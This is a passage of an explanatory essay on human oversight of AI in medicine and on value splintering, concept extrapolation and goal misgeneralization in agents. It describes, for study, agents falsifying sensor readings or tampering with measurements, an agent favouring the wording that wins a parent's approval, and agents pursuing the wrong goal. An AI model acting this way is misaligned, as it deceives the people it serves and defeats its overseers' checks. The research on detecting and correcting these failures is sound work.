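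AI output can also help reviewers. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared three ways of adding it to radiologists' readings. The AUROC was 0.830 without AI and 0.840, 0.843 and 0.884 with the three methods. The first two gains were small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, so the benefit seems to depend on how the AI is used. After seeing the AI's interpretation, the radiologists added lesions they had left out of their first reports, most often calcifications, which are small and easy to miss.

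People can get the AI's help with less of the bias if they decide first. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious regions marked.

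In these studies, both possible answers were on the list. When a case fits none of the system's categories, a list of candidates could do more harm. A doctor who is asked "mole or melanoma?" may choose one without considering Merkel cell carcinoma. The clinic could ask for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the system's candidates. For an out-of-focus picture, the reason is the useful part, because staff who read "too blurred to tell" know to take another.

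The wording of the reason also matters. Most of the photographs the clinic's system refuses show moles or melanomas, so the message "possible new disease" would usually be a false alarm, and doctors would learn to ignore it. "Unlike the training photographs" is more accurate because it allows for either a pale mole or something new. None of these studies compared such messages on unlisted diseases. A clinic could run the comparison itself by showing doctors the reason for a random half of refused cases.

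### Evidence from practice

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, is the best-known test of deferral in medicine. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to work with a diagnostic AI that nobody can retrain (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). It takes the AI's confidence score for an image and decides whether to accept the AI's answer or use the ordinary clinical process. To set it up, they needed past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed result, which they used to estimate the score ranges in which clinicians had done better than the AI.

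Researchers tested CoDoC, which defers some cases to human readers, on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The ordinary process used two readers, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to that process, it detected at least as many cancers, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which is about a fifth fewer false alarms (the paper's summary gives 25%). The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC also improved on every individual reader whose decisions it had not learned from.

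A second test used five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did not improve on the two most accurate. To find out whether a better method could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let the deferral rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule achieved almost no improvement. A builder can run the same check before hiring reviewers. If a rule fitted to the test answers can't beat the AI alone, no rule fitted without them will do so using the same confidence scores.

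These results came from replaying old decisions. The clinicians didn't know that a system would choose between their answer and the AI's, and they had not spent the day working only on cases that were hard for the AI. CoDoC also depends entirely on the AI's confidence score, so if the AI confidently mislabeled a disease, the case would never reach a person.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later extended the idea with a system for grading liver scarring. The model was better at early scarring and radiologists were better at cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number a radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92%.

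Prospective trials, which follow patients as they arrive, have mostly tested a simpler arrangement, in which the AI's risk score decides how many people read a mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI support, which sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped with the reading (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). The main worry was cancers that appear between screenings, which screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

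A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, examinations the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Among women who had ordinary digital mammography, it also increased the number called back for tests. Because the radiologists had both AI support and fewer cases, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

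Both trials are good evidence that an AI can safely take over some routine reading. They are weaker evidence about cases that don't fit the AI's concepts, because screening only determines whether a woman needs further tests. Even a rare tumour belongs under "yes", so labels this broad leave few cases without a label.

### The reviewer's workload

A Dutch research team tested a version closer to the deferral rule on past mammograms. The AI decided when it was confident, and radiologists read the examinations it was uncertain about. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would have read 38.1% fewer examinations, and that only one cancer found at screening would have been missed because the AI was confident but wrong. The researchers didn't measure reading time, however. If the remaining examinations each took 50% longer because they were harder,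 radiologists would save only about 7% of their time.

Patients may not accept the arrangement either. RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* quotes researcher Sarah Verboom as saying that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. In her study, the AI alone would have made the decision for 19% of the women called back. She suggested that radiologists could also review those cases, which would offset some of the reduction in their workload.

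In the skin clinic, the time a doctor spends on review for each misfit found depends on how rare misfits are. At two minutes each, the 535 refused photographs in the earlier example take almost 18 hours to review. Even a doctor who recognises all 40 unlisted diseases among them spends about 27 minutes per disease found, and most of the other photographs show moles. Long runs of ordinary cases may make a reviewer less attentive, as uneventful drives may have made the operator in Tempe. The clinic can check for this by adding a few known misfits to the queue and recording how often each reviewer catches them at different times of day.

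### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As adopted, the high-risk group includes many medical devices, as well as systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

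These duties concern what an overseer can do. They generally don't require a person to check each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A skin classifier that labels 95% of photographs without review could therefore comply if staff can monitor and overrule it.

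The Act also sets no refusal threshold, minimum accuracy for reviewers or limit on how many cases one person may handle. It requires measures proportionate to the risk, which leaves the numbers to providers, technical standards and eventually the courts. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still defer to the system too readily, so a provider that wants evidence of effective oversight should measure how often reviewers correct the system's mistakes, including mistakes on cases whose correct class is missing from the label set.

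A competent reviewer with full authority to overrule the system can still be unable to decide how to classify the child's tumour. The Act lets the reviewer reject the label "melanoma", but it doesn't determine who in the clinic may decide what the label should mean for the next child.

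## When the concept that stops fitting is a value

A doctor who disagrees with a classifier's label can ignore it. But suppose the clinic replaces the classifier with an *agent*, a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and has it book operations so that every melanoma is removed. When the child's case comes up, the agent has to act on some meaning of "melanoma", even if no one in the clinic has settled on one. If it learned to identify melanomas by how the cells look, it will book extensive surgery for a growth that would probably have done no harm.

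Goals such as "protect people" and "improve wellbeing" are harder still. Nobody can fully define either, so the agent has to learn the concept from examples, and those come from the world as it was when somebody collected them. An agent can also change that world, whereas a classifier only receives the photographs that the clinic takes. Training pushes the agent towards any action that raises its score, including actions that create cases its examples never covered.

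### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong and his co-authors use four terms for this problem and its possible solution. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains them with the example of death.

The concept of death has undergone the *model splintering* described earlier. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain came with it. Now a patient whose heart stops during surgery can be walking the next day, so a stopped heart no longer reliably comes with the other signs of death.

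*Value splintering* occurs when a goal depends on a concept that no longer fits. A police program with the old definition of death would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. An agent can also cause the splintering itself. If its goal is to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, the readings will stop matching the actual level once the agent finds a way to falsify them.

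The aim of *concept extrapolation* is to keep as much of a concept's meaning as possible after such a split. Doctors did this when they began defining death by the brain instead of the heart, and they would have to do it again if they learned to rebuild brains. *Value extrapolation* does the same for a concept that a goal depends on. For example, an agent meant to prevent deaths would have to work out what counts as a death in a hospital where surgeons stop hearts on purpose.

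In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says he thinks the moral claim that all men are created equal leads fairly directly to votes for women, although the people who wrote it did not have that in mind. A concept can have one clear successor, as the older idea of energy did after relativity, or several, as with "temperature," which now means both a quantity in physics and how hot or cold a person feels.

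Armstrong puts all such changes on one scale, from a car painted a new colour to a new physics. Almost any change then counts as splintering, even when the answer is not in doubt, as nobody doubts that a repainted car is still a car. An agent therefore can't decide when to stop just by detecting that its model has splintered.

### An agent that replaces its physics

A goal can also lose its meaning when nothing outside the agent changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal now refers to nothing in the agent's description of the world, and the agent cannot plan until it has a translation of the goal into the new physics.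 De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its observations, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent's builders care about the world itself, and an agent whose goal is a signal may manipulate the signal, as in the carbon dioxide sensor example.

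He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ turn each state of the new model into a state of the old one. The value of a new state s is then

U(φ(s)).

If the translation φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent averages their values. A program chooses φ by testing how close it comes to making the two models interchangeable. For each candidate, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It repeats the test in the other direction, compares the observations the two models predict, and keeps the candidate with the smallest total mismatch.

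De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent kept its goal. The translation also split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares.

Suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.503. The 0.503 measures how alike the squares are in the two models. It is not evidence of how much the person who set the goal would value having the agent stand on the middle square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models, but a faster version would still provide no evidence of what that person would value.

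### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on misread goals use CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal.

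In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the builder meant the colour or the shape, and the training mazes fit either goal.

A builder who suspects such a coincidence can break it during training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This takes little effort and should come first, but the builder has to think of the coincidence and sometimes vary it a lot. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite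 a large area.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal after training, without using any rewards from the new levels. They used a program called ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, in these steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The standard agent they compared it with had 100,000 such levels and 200 million time steps.
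2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps.
3. Have ACE compare these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one that was high at the right-hand end and one that was high at the coin.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which one is right.
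5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate supplying the reward.

A second version did not ask the person and instead maximised the average of the two candidates. The table gives the results on new levels with the coin placed at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over random rightward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | |
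| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The random policy does well because the coin often lies on the way. The standard agent's small advantage over it probably comes from avoiding monsters and pits, not from looking for the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the agent with the chosen reward turned back to get the coin.

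### What the coin experiment supports

Chance in the choice of levels doesn't explain these differences. Armstrong and colleagues tested the standard agent and the agent with the chosen reward on 50,000 levels each, so the uncertainty from that source is about 0.2 percentage points. However, the improved agents had extra training in the new levels and the standard agent had none. A fairer comparison would include an agent given the same extra training with "go right" as its reward. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original amount, and practice at going right would hardly teach an agent to turn back, so the new reward probably explains most of the improvement, though the experiment can't show exactly how much.

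There were also only two candidates, and a person could tell which was which by looking at two pictures. "Wellbeing" might have dozens of candidates, and no single picture would show what an agent had taken it to mean. Even with the right reward, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels.

The agent also had to explore before it had a corrected goal. That is harmless in a game, but an agent whose first mistake could kill someone would need to find the right goal the first time it meets unfamiliar data. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples, and that his company, Aligned AI, was aiming for a system that could do this.

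Outsiders could not check the 2023 result because ACE was proprietary. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, 2025) have since published a version that sorts images or text into two classes, but they did not repeat the CoinRun experiment. ACE is a diversification method like those described earlier, but it finds the new inputs on which its classifiers already differ most and trains them to differ more confidently on those. The classifiers can still agree on the rest.

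The builder has to supply a minimum for the share of new inputs on which the concepts conflict. ACE beat its rivals when the minimum was 10% and the concepts conflicted on a tenth of the inputs, but it did poorly when the minimum was 50% and they conflicted on fewer than half. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case none of the candidates is the concept the builder wanted.

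One of their tests resembles the carbon dioxide sensor example. A language model has to judge whether an outcome was good or whether someone tampered with the measurements to make it look good. The labelled cases contain no tampering, so good outcomes and good measurements always occur together, and a classifier could learn to detect either one. Tampering only makes outcomes look better than they are, so when two classifiers disagree, the builder can keep the one that answers "bad" without asking anyone to choose.

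ACE came within 1% of the best method's AUROC on one dataset. On the other, it clearly beat the simpler methods but not the best one, which looks for direct signs of tampering. This is encouraging for values that an agent might fake, but it does not extend to "melanoma" or "death", where the structure of the problem does not show which meaning is the safe one. Armstrong told AXRP that he hoped for a general formula to identify this kind of cheating, and gave a 40% chance that one exists.

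### Stop, hedge, ask or extrapolate

If the agent meant to prevent deaths encounters its first heart transplant, it could take death to mean either that the heart stops or that the brain permanently stops working.

If the agent stops, it takes no part in the operation, but the patient may die of heart failure. Doing nothing therefore needs its own justification, as with the self-driving car.

A cautious system would avoid anything that counts as a death under either meaning, but here that rules out both choices. The operation stops the heart, and without it the brain will eventually die too. Caution worked in CoinRun because the agent could pick up the coin and then continue to the end of the level.

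How the agent combines the candidates also matters. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between two possible goals, and an hour earns 1.1 points on the first or 1 point on the second. If the agent maximizes the average of the two scores, it spends all ten hours on the first goal, so a slight difference in scale makes it abandon the second. One option Armstrong suggests is to add the logarithms of the scores instead. That sum is highest at five hours each, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the agent will always spend some time on both goals.

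No such formula helps when the candidates are exact opposites. If every gain under one is an equal loss under the other, their average is zero for every action. Armstrong accepts that conservative mixtures don't really work for directly opposed values, and calls them a placeholder for a fuller method. He expects most disagreements about values to be milder and to leave room for compromise, because people usually get less from each extra unit of something they already have.

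Asking is the best policy in the transplant case, if there is time. Any doctor could answer, and the answer would cover every later transplant. An agent that extrapolated might reach the same answer by working out why people care about death. But it might reach a wrong answer just as confidently, and nobody would check the answer before the agent acted.

### Agents that ask a mentor

An agent that needs a person for every decision isn't much use, so it matters whether it can ask less often without becoming dangerous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this question for mistakes that nobody can undo. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Small risks add up quickly, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

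Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But under two assumptions, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall towards zero. The first, *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L × d compared with asking again, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The second is that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn.

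*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to achieve a goal. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which until it has taken one of them. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, then under similar assumptions its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

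Progress may be extremely slow, however. If n is the number of measurements that describe a situation and T is the number of steps, their limit on the total reward lost grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The average loss per step therefore shrinks as

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Reducing this limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one measurement and 10²² times as many with ten. Real agents may do much better than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

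The guarantee also depends on what the measurements include. If they record walls and monsters but not the coin, two situations can look identical and require opposite moves. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found something close to this in CoinRun. They let a standard agent hand control to an expert agent that had trained with the coin in random places. When the agent asked for help if it was uncertain about its next move, it got the coin more often than it did without help. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had gone past the coin.

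They then tried a novelty detector. It barely improved on uncertainty when applied to the raw images, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking the expert at random moments. Random requests did significantly better than requests based on uncertainty, probably because more of them came early enough for the expert to steer towards the coin.

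To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. This would be cheating in practice, but it shows what information each program had. The program that received the whole image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It asked mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers suspect that the agent's features don't record the coin.

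This is the same failure as in the image classifier whose features did not separate dogs from cats. An agent can't ask about a distinction it never learned to make. A builder should therefore base the decision to ask on a separate source of information, such as a broadly pretrained image model, and test whether the agent asks before it makes the mistake. The average score doesn't show whether the agent asked in time, because asking improved the score even when it came too late.

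### When people have no settled answer

The mentor in these studies always has an answer, but the clinic's pathologists may not agree on one for the child's tumour. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor is of little use if the mentor is guessing.

Armstrong thinks this is common. He told AXRP that for most people the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined. He doesn't believe human values have a true essence that an agent could discover by asking enough questions. But he argues that people have still built workable values out of inconsistent feelings, and gives legal equality as an example. It leaves out much of what people feel about fairness, and a different history might have produced a different version, but societies can organise themselves around it. The example supports his claim that extrapolation can succeed, but legal equality took centuries of argument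 among the people affected, which an agent deciding in an afternoon would skip.

The way an agent words a question can also shape the answer. Armstrong says the right story can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. In the clinic, the agent could defensibly ask about the child's tumour either "Should we remove this cancer?" or "Should we operate on a growth that will probably never cause harm?", and a parent might well say yes to the first and no to the second. If training rewards the agent for getting approval, the agent may learn to prefer the wording that gets a yes.

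*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that in such cases "consent" can mean either explicit approval, which the agent has obtained, or a choice free of manipulation, which it may have undermined. "Transparency" can likewise mean giving clear explanations or giving explanations that match how the system actually reached its decision. The paper adds that retraining on new preferences doesn't help, because people express them in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong as a general rule, since doctors did revise the meaning of "death", but it is a fair warning to a builder who asks raters only whether an explanation was "transparent".

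Watching what people do instead of asking them has a similar problem. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment (2023)* considers a program that infers people's goals from their routes through a grid. Some goals are reachable only by someone who takes account of notches in the grid. A person who ignores the notches may go to a goal they like less because they think the better one is out of reach. A program that doesn't allow for this may wrongly infer that they prefer the goal they went to.

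### Whether extrapolation can be avoided

An agent built to stop whenever a concept could have more than one meaning would hardly ever act. If ten features of a concept have always gone together, there are 1,022 ways for some of them to appear without the rest. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that the record of Bitcoin transactions grows almost every day, so almost every day is new in at least one respect, and any value could in principle change its meaning at that point.

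Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but replied that most of it has nothing to do with what people value. New data can also narrow the possibilities. A picture of two identical digits, one above the other, contains hundreds of curves that a classifier could use. If the new pictures only separate the top digit from the bottom one, the system needs just two candidates, one for each digit. Data alone can't do all the filtering, though. He conceded that people use their own values to judge which changes are relevant, so somebody has to put that judgement into the system.

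He regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, and says that relying on it to settle ambiguities is "ultimately not going to work". He thinks the larger problem is making sure that the right meaning is among the candidates in the first place. He also argues that *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it, is itself an extrapolation of the idea of a well-intentioned assistant. An agent that defers to people still needs a concept of who counts as a person, what counts as an instruction, and when an answer is reliable.

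This is a good argument that every agent has to extrapolate something, but a weaker one for letting an agent extrapolate its main goal on its own. An agent following the rule "ask the surgeon before treating a stopped heart as a death" has to recognise surgeons in new hospitals, which is a much smaller step than working out for itself why death is bad. Armstrong himself says that no theory shows whether extrapolating human values will succeed or fail, and that the question needs experiments, which so far have involved coins, birds and smiling faces.

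The clinic can test whether its staff have a settled preference by describing the child's tumour to some of them in one wording and to the rest in the other. If both groups give the same answer, the agent can probably rely on it for similar children. If the answers depend on the wording, there is no settled preference for the agent to learn, and asking more questions won't produce one. The clinic then has to make a decision, record who made it, and tell the agent which children it covers.
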